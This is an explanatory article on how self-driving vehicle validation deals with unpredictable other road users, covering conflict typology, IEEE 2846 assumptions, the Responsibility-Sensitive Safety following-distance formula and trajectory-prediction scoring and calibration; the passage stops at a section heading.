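# How automated-vehicle validation handles interaction with other road users whose behaviour is unknown

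## What has to be shown, and why other road users make it hard

Automated-vehicle validation means showing that a self-driving vehicle will drive safely in actual use. The vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. The vehicle shares the road with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, but its makers do not control these people and cannot observe how they decide what to do. A common example of this difficulty is a car cutting in ahead of an automated vehicle on a motorway, and most of the field's basic terms apply to this case.

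### A cut-in on the motorway

Suppose an automated vehicle is keeping pace with the traffic and has left a comfortable gap behind the lorry in front. A slower car in the next lane moves into that gap without signalling. If neither the automated vehicle nor the car changes speed or course, they will collide.

The ADS deals with the car in four stages. It perceives the car through cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It predicts where the car will be over the next few seconds. Its planner then chooses the vehicle's own path and speed in response, and the brakes and steering carry out that choice. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2024) describes the process more broadly as sensing, thinking and acting. Prediction is a separate stage here because it depends on what the unknown driver will do. Engineers can check the car's measured position against a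 more accurate instrument, but they can't check a forecast of the driver's next move until the driver has made it.

Every ADS that cannot drive everywhere has an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and traffic it was designed for. The ODD determines which behaviour of other people a validation has to cover, since a system confined to city streets will never meet a motorway cut-in. An ODD can also shrink. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, described how California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on the state's motorways after three of its vehicles entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. The ban took effect on 11 November 2026 and the department announced it six days later, according to Paoletto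 (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then paused driverless motorway rides in its other markets too, but continued to operate on city streets.

The cut-in is a conflict, a situation in which two road users will collide unless at least one changes course or speed. *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, uses a somewhat wider definition from the standards body ISO that also includes crashes and passes at an unsafe distance. Crashes are rare in recordings of everyday driving, and a shared definition lets researchers study near misses alongside them.

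In the same typology, written by Waymo staff, the car that cuts in is the initiator, whose surprising action starts the conflict, and the automated vehicle is the responder, which must react. An action counts as surprising here if it departs from what a statistical model of traffic at that place would lead an observer to expect, whether or not anyone in either vehicle was startled.

Surprise also helps with timing reactions. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) addresses the lack of a clear starting point for measuring reaction time in much real traffic, and builds on a proposal to start timing when surprising evidence first appears. In the cut-in, that might be when the vehicle first drifts towards the lane line or when it crosses the line, and the choice changes the measured reaction time. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the automated-driving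 company Nuro, notes that some definitions of the starting point yield negative reaction times, because a driver can respond to cues before the moment marked by an observer with complete information.

Initiating a conflict is different from being at fault. Kusano and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes suddenly for a child and is hit by a tailgater. The braking driver initiated the conflict, but the law would normally blame the tailgater. A vehicle can also respond in one conflict and initiate another within seconds, as when the automated vehicle brakes hard for the cut-in and forces a van behind it to brake as well.

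Developers therefore test both roles, but learn different things from each. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reconstructed real crashes in simulation and put the company's software in the place of each vehicle in turn. In the 52 of 91 simulations where the software was the initiator, it avoided every crash, largely by yielding when it should and obeying signals. This is welcome but unsurprising, since each crash depended on a bad action that the software did not repeat. When the software is the responder, another road user still takes that action.

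### What is unknown about the other driver

A policy is the rule by which a road user or a system turns what it perceives into action. Engineers can run the ADS's policy repeatedly on the same input and record its output, but they cannot do this with the policy of a driver who cuts in front of the vehicle.

Kusano and colleagues point out that after most crashes nobody can interview or observe the people involved to learn what they were thinking, and video and vehicle data are often all that remains. Their typology is therefore limited to causes that are visible from outside, such as where a driver's head was turned. But different causes can produce the same lane change. The driver may have failed to notice the automated vehicle, may have decided late to change lanes, or may habitually force a way into small gaps. The cause affects what happens next, because a driver who hadn't noticed the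 vehicle may swerve back on seeing it, while one who forces a way in is counting on the other vehicle to brake.

Policies also differ between people and places. Waymo (2020) observes that probably no two drivers among anyone's family and friends have the same skill, experience and accident history. Some of the variation comes from traffic law. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021) cites Austria, where a road user who gives up the right of way must signal it. A system that had learned to wait for such a signal would misread drivers in a country without the rule. The paper also questions an assumption common in mathematical models of traffic, that each party knows the other is there, because distraction and blocked views often make it false. Its examples come from junctions and roundabouts, but the point also applies on motorways, where a driver who has not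 checked the mirror may not know there is another vehicle to negotiate with.

The hardest problem for validation is that other drivers' behaviour may depend on the vehicle under test. A driver in the next lane may move into the gap if the automated vehicle eases off early, but stay put if it closes up. A software release that changes the vehicle's spacing will therefore meet somewhat different traffic from the release before. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) describe how developers have responded to the difficulty of mixed traffic partly by building caution into their systems. Caution is easy to notice, and over time people who learn that automated vehicles always give way could start to cut in on them more often. We can't predict whether they will from records collected before the vehicles arrived.

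### Indifferent, obstructive and hostile parties

So far, the driver who cuts in has only wanted to get past the automated vehicle. Most road users are similarly indifferent or cooperative. They make mistakes and bend rules, but they want to arrive unhurt, and over many miles their behaviour forms patterns that a developer can measure.

A deliberately obstructive person wants to make the vehicle stop, wait or give way, whether for amusement, in protest or to gain a few seconds. A driver might cut in and then slow down just to watch the automated vehicle brake. Concern for their own safety still limits what such people will do, but how often they obstruct the vehicle depends on how it reacts and how widely its reactions are known.

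A hostile party wants the system to fail and may accept or intend injury. In the extreme case, the party is armed. When other drivers are indifferent to the system, a developer can reasonably weigh a dangerous situation by how seldom it occurs. But a hostile party that has discovered such a situation can cause it at will, so its past rarity is a poor guide to the risk.

A recording of one cut-in seldom shows which sort of person was driving. The typology by Kusano and colleagues classifies observable behaviour, not intent, so it puts emergency vehicles answering a call in the same "reckless" group as speeding drivers. Industry methods don't correspond exactly to the three kinds of party either. Waymo's 2020 account covers other road users' actions under behavioural testing and malicious actors under cybersecurity. Someone who attacks the vehicle only by driving badly near it, without interfering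 with its software or communications, seems not to fit clearly under either heading.

### Why neither miles nor a list of manoeuvres is enough

The most direct way to validate a vehicle would be to drive it a great deal and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how much driving that would take. If p is the chance of a fatality in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than p, a developer needs that chance to fall to 5%, which happens when n is about 3/p. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the RAND researchers used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which means driving 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to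 cover that distance. A death during the test lengthens it, and proving that the vehicle is better than that rate, rather than no worse, can take far more driving.

*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* objects that each software version closely resembles the one before, so earlier miles ought to count for something. This is fair, though the article concedes that no fixed version will get hundreds of millions of miles of testing until fleets become very large. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, by the company's count, than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that firm conclusions remain difficult because the software and vehicles keep changing. A good average over all roads can also hide a recurring fault in construction zones, as the California ban suggests. Most of Waymo's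 miles came after it had started carrying passengers, so they could not inform the decision to start.

Supervised test miles before release are also biased, because they tend to underrepresent the situations that validation most needs. Roy-Singh and colleagues note that safety drivers in test vehicles drive defensively, which makes conflicts started by other people rare in the data.

With a list of test manoeuvres, a developer doesn't have to wait for a cut-in to happen in traffic and can stage one on a track or in simulation as often as it likes. But the gap, both speeds, the sharpness of the lane change, the road surface and the position of surrounding traffic can all vary, and eight such quantities tried at ten values each already make a hundred million combinations. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) call this "parameter explosion" in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated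 Driving System* and consider it worse in cities than on motorways. More computing power lets a developer test more combinations, but not situations that nobody thought to list. The other car in a staged test also follows a script, so the test shows how the ADS copes with the driver behaviour that the script writer imagined.

Waymo concluded that no single validation method is sufficient and that several must be used together. The company has some interest in that conclusion because its own combination includes scenarios and measures that it keeps private, but regulators have reached much the same view. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global rules for automated vehicles were adopted in June 2026. The rules require a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests.

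### Verification, validation and the reacting road user

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets a particular requirement, from validation, which checks that the verified system serves its purpose. For the cut-in, a requirement might be that the vehicle starts braking within a set time after another car crosses the lane line, and engineers can verify that on a test track. A vehicle that met this requirement every time would still fail validation if it braked so sharply that the traffic behind kept running into it. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar argue that design specifications alone cannot determine whether an automated vehicle is safe, because its safety includes how it behaves among other people. Someone must also decide what counts as good enough, and developers often do so by comparing the vehicle with a reference driver, a mathematical model of a human in the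 same situation.

Much of the evidence comes from replaying recorded traffic, which makes it hard to account for how other people would react. In open-loop testing, a developer scores the system's outputs, such as its forecast of where the car will go, against a recording that those outputs cannot change. In closed-loop testing, the outputs move the vehicle and affect what happens next. Many simulations have features of both. The simulated vehicle moves as its software directs, while all other road users repeat their recorded tracks. Roy-Singh and colleagues class this arrangement as open-loop because the other road users cannot respond.

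Replaying recorded traffic can produce false collisions or hide possible conflicts. Suppose the automated vehicle held its speed in the recording, but the new software brakes for the cut-in. The recorded van behind does not slow down, so the simulator logs a collision that a real van driver might easily have avoided. Or suppose the recorded driver saw the automated vehicle close by and abandoned the lane change. On replay, that driver backs off again even if the new software leaves an inviting gap, so the simulation misses a conflict that could well have happened.

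Roy-Singh and colleagues use a model to supply the missing reaction. They simulate a range of human reaction times and braking strengths, weight each outcome by its probability, and record the result as a fraction of a collision. In their worked example, a cyclist crosses in front of a car, and the modelled drivers avoid a collision 50% of the time, cause property damage 30% of the time and cause injury 20% of the time. On more than 300 reconstructed collisions and near misses, the method's total was within 1% of the true total. That supports the model for people responding to other people, but they may respond differently to a car with nobody at the wheel. There is a similar doubt about fully closed-loop simulation, where road users do react, but only according to a policy that somebody has written or fitted to data.

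The work follows a rough order. A developer states its assumptions about other road users, tests the predictions and planning that depend on them, builds scenarios and chooses a pass mark. Certification comes next, followed by lessons from crashes, checks on released vehicles and, where the equipment exists, messages from other vehicles. One can then ask how well these methods work against people who interfere on purpose, and against an armed opponent.

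## Stating what other road users may be assumed to do

A driver in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with cars in front, behind and on both sides, cannot rule out a crash, because any of those cars might swerve or brake at any moment. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to show that no vehicle can guarantee its own safety in traffic. A vehicle could avoid ever being in that position only by staying out of traffic. Similarly, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that traffic on city streets would come to a standstill if a vehicle treated every parked car as hiding a child about to run out.

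A developer therefore has to rule some behaviour out, but ruling out too much is dangerous. If the planner is designed on the assumption that the car in front never brakes hard, the vehicle will follow closely and may run into the first car that does. Every safety argument for an ADS contains limits of this kind, even if nobody has written them down. An unwritten limit may be only a number in the planner's settings, where an assessor won't see it. Writing it down changes the claim from "the vehicle will not hit the car in front" to "the vehicle will not hit the car in front unless that car brakes harder than 8 m/s²", which people can compare with how cars actually brake. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) cites Japanese tests in which trained drivers making emergency stops reached about 7.6 m/s².

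### The IEEE standards

The international engineering body IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022 as a minimum list of these assumptions. The list covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition doesn't give a figure for this rate, and much of the later argument is about that missing figure.

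For each driving situation, the working group asked which parts of another road user's motion matter for safety, and put a limit on each. Its overview of the standard gives seven situations, with these sample limits:

| Situation of the automated vehicle | Sample limits on the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving alongside someone | Sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
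| Driving between a leader and a follower | Follower's hardest acceleration, weakest braking and response time |
| Meeting a pedestrian or cyclist who is crossing | Speed, rate of turning, response time |
| Meeting someone coming the other way | Hardest acceleration, weakest braking, drift within the lane |
| Crossing a junction with a clear view | Hardest and weakest braking, rate of turning, response time |
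| Crossing a junction with a blocked view | Hardest braking, rate of turning, forward and sideways acceleration |

The third row matters for the motorway cut-in because how hard the automated vehicle can safely brake depends on how soon and how firmly the driver of the van behind will brake.

The standard gives all these limits as symbols without values, because sensible values differ between a campus road and a motorway. A developer must assume some maximum braking for the car in front but chooses the number, and the standard sets no pass mark for any situation. A developer can therefore follow the standard and still choose badly. The IEEE working group states on its page that the standard does not cover errors of perception or prediction and does not guarantee overall safety. In early 2022 the group knew of only two regulations that gave numbers: a German rule that lets developers assume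 cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN lane-keeping regulation that classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

IEEE 3321, a recommended practice published in April 2025, covers ways to find values for a given situation, update them as the situation unfolds, and check them against the output of the safety model that uses them (IEEE, 2025). In the cut-in, a developer might apply the limits for a car alongside until the car starts to cross the lane line, and then the limits for a car ahead. If the resulting model required gaps that could not be kept on any motorway, the developer would have to reconsider the values.

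The amendment IEEE 2846a adds situations and road users. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that formal publication would follow in the summer. The same report lists the working group's eight voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators sometimes attend as observers. The companies know the subject well, but they are also deciding what their own products must allow for, so outsiders have good reason to examine the values they choose.

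### Drawing limits from recorded traffic

The most obvious way to find a value is to record traffic and take the largest observed. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) did this in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* for four situations adapted from IEEE 2846. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Their program treated each car in turn as the automated vehicle, picked out nearby road users that fitted one of the situations, and stored the highest value of each quantity.

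Some of the results are plausible. The fastest of 1,464 pedestrian crossings reached 8.2 m/s, a sprint that a developer who assumed walking pace would have missed. Other results are limited by how little three hours of drone recording can cover. The limit for pedestrians walking ahead of a car came from three cases, and Certad and colleagues warn that it may not be representative. In 73 cases of cyclists alongside a car, the limit on sideways speed was zero, although the same cyclists wandered by up to 0.66 m within their path. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was only 2.0 m/s², because no one made an emergency stop during the recording.

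A maximum depends on the length of the recording, since more data can only raise it, and a single tracking error can set it. A percentile, such as the value that 99% of cases stay within, is steadier, but it excludes the most extreme cases by design. Its meaning also depends on how common the situation is. If cars ahead slow down twenty times an hour, the excluded 1% of cases occur about once every five hours.

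de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, deal with this by fixing a rate per hour of driving. They multiply the number of times per hour that a situation occurs by the share of cases outside the limits, and choose the limits so that the product equals a threshold. Their data came from 63 hours of driving by 20 people on a mixed route, with 1,300 cases of a car ahead slowing down, or 20.6 an hour. For a threshold of 0.1 per hour, or once in ten hours, the limits must therefore contain 99.51% of cases.

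They then estimated the limits in two ways. One smooths all the recorded cases into a continuous distribution. The other uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the tails of distributions. It fits a standard curve to only the hardest tenth of the braking cases and extends it beyond the data. The smoothed distribution gave a limit of 3.01 m/s² on the average braking of the car ahead, and the fitted tail gave 2.34 m/s². At a threshold of once in a hundred hours, the limits rose to 5.41 and 3.36 m/s².

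The last two figures differ widely, and neither is easy to prefer. A hundred hours is longer than the 63 hours of recording, so both methods were estimating behaviour that might not have occurred in the data. The fitted tail has better theoretical support for such estimates, but in this form it limits only braking, while the smoothed distribution handles speed and braking together. Handling quantities together can matter because separate limits can admit combinations that hardly ever occur. For example, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association found that in motorway cut-ins the speed difference between the two cars depends on the automated vehicle's speed and the distance between them.

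No statistical method can choose the threshold. The Japanese framework refers to social acceptability but gives no number. An event that one car meets only once in a hundred hours would occur about a hundred times a day across a fleet of a thousand vehicles each driving ten hours a day, so it is hard to call it unforeseeable.

### Following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns limits like these into rules for driving. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues developed it at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They reduced the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others, to five rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should not take the right of way when others fail to give it, should be careful where the view is limited, and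 should avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another.

The first rule needs a safe following distance. Suppose an automated vehicle is following a car along a single lane, and the car ahead brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The formula for the smallest safe gap, d, is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r is the speed of the automated vehicle at the rear and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The automated vehicle takes a response time ρ before it brakes, and in that time it may still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B.

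The formula compares where the two vehicles stop. During the response time, the automated vehicle covers v_r·ρ at its starting speed, and up to ½·a·ρ² more if it is accelerating. By then its speed may have risen to v_r + a·ρ, and braking steadily at b from that speed takes a further (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b, which is the third term. The car in front travels at least v_f²/2B while braking, and the last term subtracts that distance. If the total is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

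In this example, both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The automated vehicle takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The first three terms are then 15 m, 0.25 m and 120.1 m, which add up to about 135.4 m. The rest of the calculation depends on the assumption about the car in front.

| Hardest braking assumed ahead | Distance the car ahead covers | Required gap | Gap in time |
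|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 75.0 m | 60.4 m | 2.0 s |
| 8 m/s² | 56.3 m | 79.1 m | 2.6 s |
| 10 m/s² (the German rule) | 45.0 m | 90.4 m | 3.0 s |
| No limit | 0 m | 135.4 m | 4.5 s |

In the last row, the automated vehicle treats the moving car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this case to show that a developer has to set some limit for traffic to flow.

A safe gap can become too short, so RSS also prescribes how the vehicle must respond when that happens. After the response time, the vehicle must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this works is by induction. The vehicle starts with a safe gap, and each period when the gap is too short begins with just enough room to stop and ends with the gap safe again or the vehicle at a standstill. The vehicle can therefore never hit the car in front, provided that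 car brakes no harder than B and doesn't roll backwards.

The proof compares only the stopping points because it assumes that the automated vehicle has weaker brakes than the car in front. Koopman and colleagues noticed that if it has better brakes, the calculation could have it stop behind that car after passing through it. They added a formula for this case. With the campus data, if the car ahead never brakes harder than 2.0 m/s², the original formula gives a required gap of zero, and the corrected one gives about 1.5 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in linking formal proofs to simulation, describes separate work that used theorem-proving software to check that RSS's rules for driving in line prevent collisions.

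### Objections to the model

The proof depends on its parameters. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two vehicles at 25 m/s with various combinations of braking ability. It ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m, with the longest gap for an automated vehicle on ice behind a car with excellent grip. They also listed events that violate the assumptions, such as a boulder falling in front of the lead car and stopping it faster than any brakes could.

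The statistical choices described above have similarly large effects. With the values of the worked example, de Gelder and Op den Camp's two limits for once in a hundred hours give gaps of about 52 m and, with the corrected formula, 6 m. Both limits come from respectable methods, but de Gelder and Op den Camp did not propose these averages as inputs to RSS, and 6 m is too short a gap for a motorway.

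Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the parameters are assumptions and reply that regulators should set them, with different values for wet or icy roads. Regulators would still have to work out which values are right. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded after buying Mobileye, suggest splitting the ODD into many small domains, each with its own limits. The vehicle would keep a long gap on an icy hill and a shorter one on dry, level road. They acknowledge that this leaves uncertainty about whether the vehicle has recognised which domain it is in. The split still seems an improvement, because engineers can test ice recognition more directly than a single limit meant for all roads.

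Critics also say that RSS makes vehicles too cautious. Other drivers can easily move into a gap of 79 m, which is a problem for the planner. Mobileye replies that the model exists partly to prevent excessive caution. The company argues that on a street lined with parked cars, the safest possible vehicle would crawl along and block traffic, and that society already accepts some risk in exchange for movement. This is a fair defence of having limits, but it doesn't help decide whether 6 or 8 m/s² is the reasonable one.

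Critics also question whether blame is a sound basis for safety. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the model's creators, told Xconomy in *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) that crashes involving self-driving cars were inevitable and that the cars' makers needed a clear notion of fault because they would be liable. But passengers in a crash gain little from their car not being at fault. Blame can also be assigned wrongly. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises the case of a vehicle that helps someone else by departing from the prescribed response.

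The defence of RSS rests on its fifth rule, which requires a vehicle to avoid a crash even when another driver is at fault, and on its stated aim of compensating for other people's reasonable mistakes. But the formal guarantee is narrower than that aim. In *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up from Mobileye, it applies when all parties comply with RSS, whereas validation has to deal with drivers who have never heard of it. Some independent researchers nevertheless accept the narrower guarantee. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is neither meaningful nor possible, and treats RSS as a way to guarantee that a vehicle will not cause one in the next second or two.

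The last objection is that the formula takes speeds and distances as known, but sensors make errors. Koopman and colleagues note that a run of bad measurements could always invalidate the proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing subsystems, so that a dangerous error occurs only if they fail together. Engineers could then test each subsystem against a much less strict target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would suffice for a goal of one death per billion hours. This estimate depends heavily on the subsystems failing independently. Heavy rain or spray could degrade a camera and a lidar at the same moment, which would make joint failure more common than calculated.

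### When an assumption turns out to be wrong

A wrong limit may go unnoticed for a long time because the other terms in the formula leave a margin. Suppose a developer assumes the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and keeps the 60.4 m gap, but that car brakes at 8 m/s². If everything else is also at its worst, the automated vehicle hits the stopped car at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. But if the automated vehicle brakes at 4.8 m/s² instead of the guaranteed 4 m/s², it stops in time. The error then shows up only as a harder stop and a smaller final gap than the safety argument predicted, so a developer who counts only crashes would miss it.

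It is better to record every time another road user exceeds a limit, whether or not danger follows. If a limit is set to be exceeded once in a hundred hours, 10,000 hours of driving should produce about a hundred records. Three hundred would mean that the original data came from different traffic or that the statistical method fitted the tail badly. Very few would suggest that the vehicle is leaving larger gaps than it needs. The records have to be counted separately for each kind of road and road user, because data from quiet suburbs could hide a poor limit for motorway junctions. Counting can't protect against someone who learns the limit and exceeds it on purpose.

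Some assumptions can be revised during the drive. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a ball rolling into the street should make the vehicle expect a child and slow down sharply, and that a vehicle might occasionally test its own brakes to confirm the value of b. *Slow Down, Move Over* takes a step towards automating the comparison. It uses the formal model to derive monitors that measure how well a simulation agrees with the model, and feeds any counterexamples back to the model.

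Slower revision depends on what developers do with unforeseen events. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association leaves these out of its pass-or-fail evaluation, but asks developers to collect those that a better system could have prevented and use them for improvement. Changing a limit then affects the rest of the argument. In the worked example, raising the limit from 6 to 8 m/s² lengthens the gap by almost 19 m. More drivers may then cut into it, so the developer also has to recheck the limits for cut-ins.

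## Testing predictions of what other road users will do

Limits such as those in IEEE 2846 describe only the worst that another driver may reasonably do, so an ADS also forecasts what each nearby road user will probably do in the next few seconds. Developers can easily test these forecasts against recorded traffic, which shows what happened next. But the usual scores measure only how closely a forecast matches the recording, and a very close match can still lead the planner to cause a collision.

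### How a predictor works

In the motorway cut-in, the predictor takes in the recent track of every nearby road user, including position, speed, heading, size and type. It also takes in the state of any traffic signals and a map of short line segments, which mark the lanes and carry the traffic rules that apply there. A neural network called an encoder turns these inputs into a numerical description of the scene. A second network, the decoder, turns the description into a handful of possible futures, often six, each with a path and a confidence score. For the car in the next lane, the output might be "stays in lane" at 70%, "moves into the gap" at 25% and "drops back" at 5%. Predicting several possible futures is called multimodal prediction, and *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder and decoder as the typical design.

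Some predictors also estimate how uncertain each predicted path is. The one used in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) gives a bell-shaped distribution of positions around each path at every moment. The planner can then prepare a separate branch of its plan for each predicted path.

Training a predictor is difficult because each recording shows only one of several possible futures. Developers commonly use a "winner-takes-all" rule, which corrects mainly the forecast closest to the recording. Zhou and colleagues write that this can lead the predictor to produce near-copies of one future and can make its confidence scores unreliable. Their method generates futures one at a time, using the earlier ones to help produce each new one. It won Waymo's 2025 challenge for predicting interactions.

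Most of this work uses a few public datasets, mainly the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Argoverse 2, nuScenes and INTERACTION. Another recent method, *LAMP* (2026), uses the lane layout to discard infeasible futures before it generates paths. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) lists DONUT (2025) among the most accurate methods. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) also cites DeMo, which separates a road user's intended direction from its changing motion, and IMPACT, which accounts for intentions.

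### Separate and joint forecasts

A predictor can forecast each road user separately or the whole scene at once. Suppose two cars approach a gap that only one can use, and each goes first half the time. Separate forecasts give each car a 50% chance of going. A planner that multiplies these probabilities will calculate a 25% chance that both cars go and a 25% chance that both wait, though in practice one nearly always gives way. A joint forecast assigns a probability to each complete scene, such as "the first car goes and the second waits".

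Scoring road users one at a time can't reveal this difference. Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, showed this with a small joint predictor that matched each possible future of the automated vehicle with a future for the traffic around it. Wang then combined every vehicle future with every traffic future, adjusting the probabilities so that the separate forecasts for the vehicle and the traffic stayed the same. Scores for individual road users didn't change, but across 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenarios and twelve trained models, the planner chose a different path in 3.0% of cases. The figure rose to 8.1% when Wang made the planner rely more heavily on the pairing.

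The experiment did not show that the original pairs led to better choices. Yadav and Meisen warn that joint forecasts have a weakness too, because they assume idealised cooperation between road users. A predictor that has learned that one of two cars always gives way will be badly wrong when neither does.

### The usual scores

The most common score is the average displacement error (ADE), the distance between the forecast and recorded positions averaged over all the time steps. Since a multimodal predictor offers several paths, benchmarks usually score only the closest one. For K forecast paths and T time steps, the result is:

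minADE = min over k of (1/T) · Σ_t ‖forecast position k at time t − recorded position at time t‖

The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance between the recorded end point and the nearest end point among the K predicted paths. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even that nearest end point is too far from the recorded one, typically more than 2 m away.

These scores are useful for catching manoeuvres that a predictor missed. If a driver cuts in and none of the six forecasts included a cut-in, minFDE will be large and the case will count as a miss. But the scores also reward a predictor for spreading its guesses, because only the best guess counts. Wang trained two small predictors on 1,000 scenes, one making separate forecasts and the other joint forecasts. The separate predictor had the better minADE (0.97 m against 1.40 m), but its most probable path had a larger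 average error (1.74 m against 1.58 m). The lower minADE is of limited help to a planner, which has to act before anyone knows which of the six paths is closest.

Averages over a whole dataset also mostly reflect easy cases. Most vehicles in nuScenes move at a nearly constant velocity over the few seconds of a forecast, according to *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026). A predictor can do well on such data by extending each car's current motion in a straight line, but that forecast is wrong for a car that cuts in.

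None of these three scores uses the predictor's probabilities, so they don't measure calibration. A predictor is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Developers can improve calibration after training by adjusting the output scores using data set aside for this, as *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) explains. Researchers have studied calibration much less than accuracy. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that current predictors are often too uncertain in familiar scenes and too confident in new or interactive ones, which is more dangerous than the reverse.

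### Two predictors with the same score

Suppose an automated vehicle is approaching a junction where an oncoming driver is waiting to turn across its path. Two predictors offer the same two paths for that driver, "yields" and "goes". The first gives "goes" a probability of 10%, and the second gives it 0.1%. In situations like this, drivers go 10% of the time.

The two predictors have the same minADE, minFDE and miss rate because they predict the same paths. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 20 to braking. For simplicity, braking always prevents a collision, and proceeding always causes one if the other driver goes.

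| | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "goes" | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected cost of proceeding | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 |
| Cost of braking | 20 | 20 |
| Planner's choice | Brake | Proceed |
| True expected cost of that choice | 20 | 100 |

With the second predictor, the vehicle collides in one such encounter in ten. Both predictors rank "yields" first, so relative ranking can't be sufficient for a planner that weighs consequences. Zhou and colleagues, however, state that confidence scores need not add up to 1, because their relative ranking is sufficient for planning.

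A logarithmic score does separate the two predictors. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, so lower is better. The first predictor averages 0.33 and the second 0.69. *DD-MDN* (2026) points out that the score is "strictly proper", which means that a predictor gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

The example also shows how much accuracy the planner needs. Braking is the better choice whenever the probability of "goes" exceeds 20/1,000, or 2%, so an estimate of 5% would be half the true rate but still lead to the right decision. Validation therefore has to establish that when the predictor gives a figure below 2%, the true rate is also below 2%. By the arithmetic that RAND applied to fatalities, about 150 such encounters in which nobody goes would support that with 95% confidence. Confirming the second predictor's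 0.1% would take about 3,000 such encounters, but 100 would almost certainly show that it is false, since about ten of the drivers would go.

Developers need to count these encounters separately from ordinary traffic. A predictor that gives every waiting driver a 10% chance of going can be perfectly calibrated on average even if drivers edging forward go half the time and the rest hardly ever do. Calibration also depends on people behaving as they did in the data, so it offers little protection against someone who pretends to yield.

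Good probabilities also don't help if the planner ignores them. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner whose final collision check considers only the most probable future of each road user. At the junction, the most probable future is that the other road user yields, so the check would let the vehicle proceed with either predictor. Hu and colleagues also tried checking every future with a probability of at least 10%. The share of cases in which no candidate plan passed then rose from 11.2% to 22.6%, so they kept the simpler check. Their choice is understandable, because a vehicle that often has no acceptable plan must often use a backup.

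### Giving planners perfect forecasts

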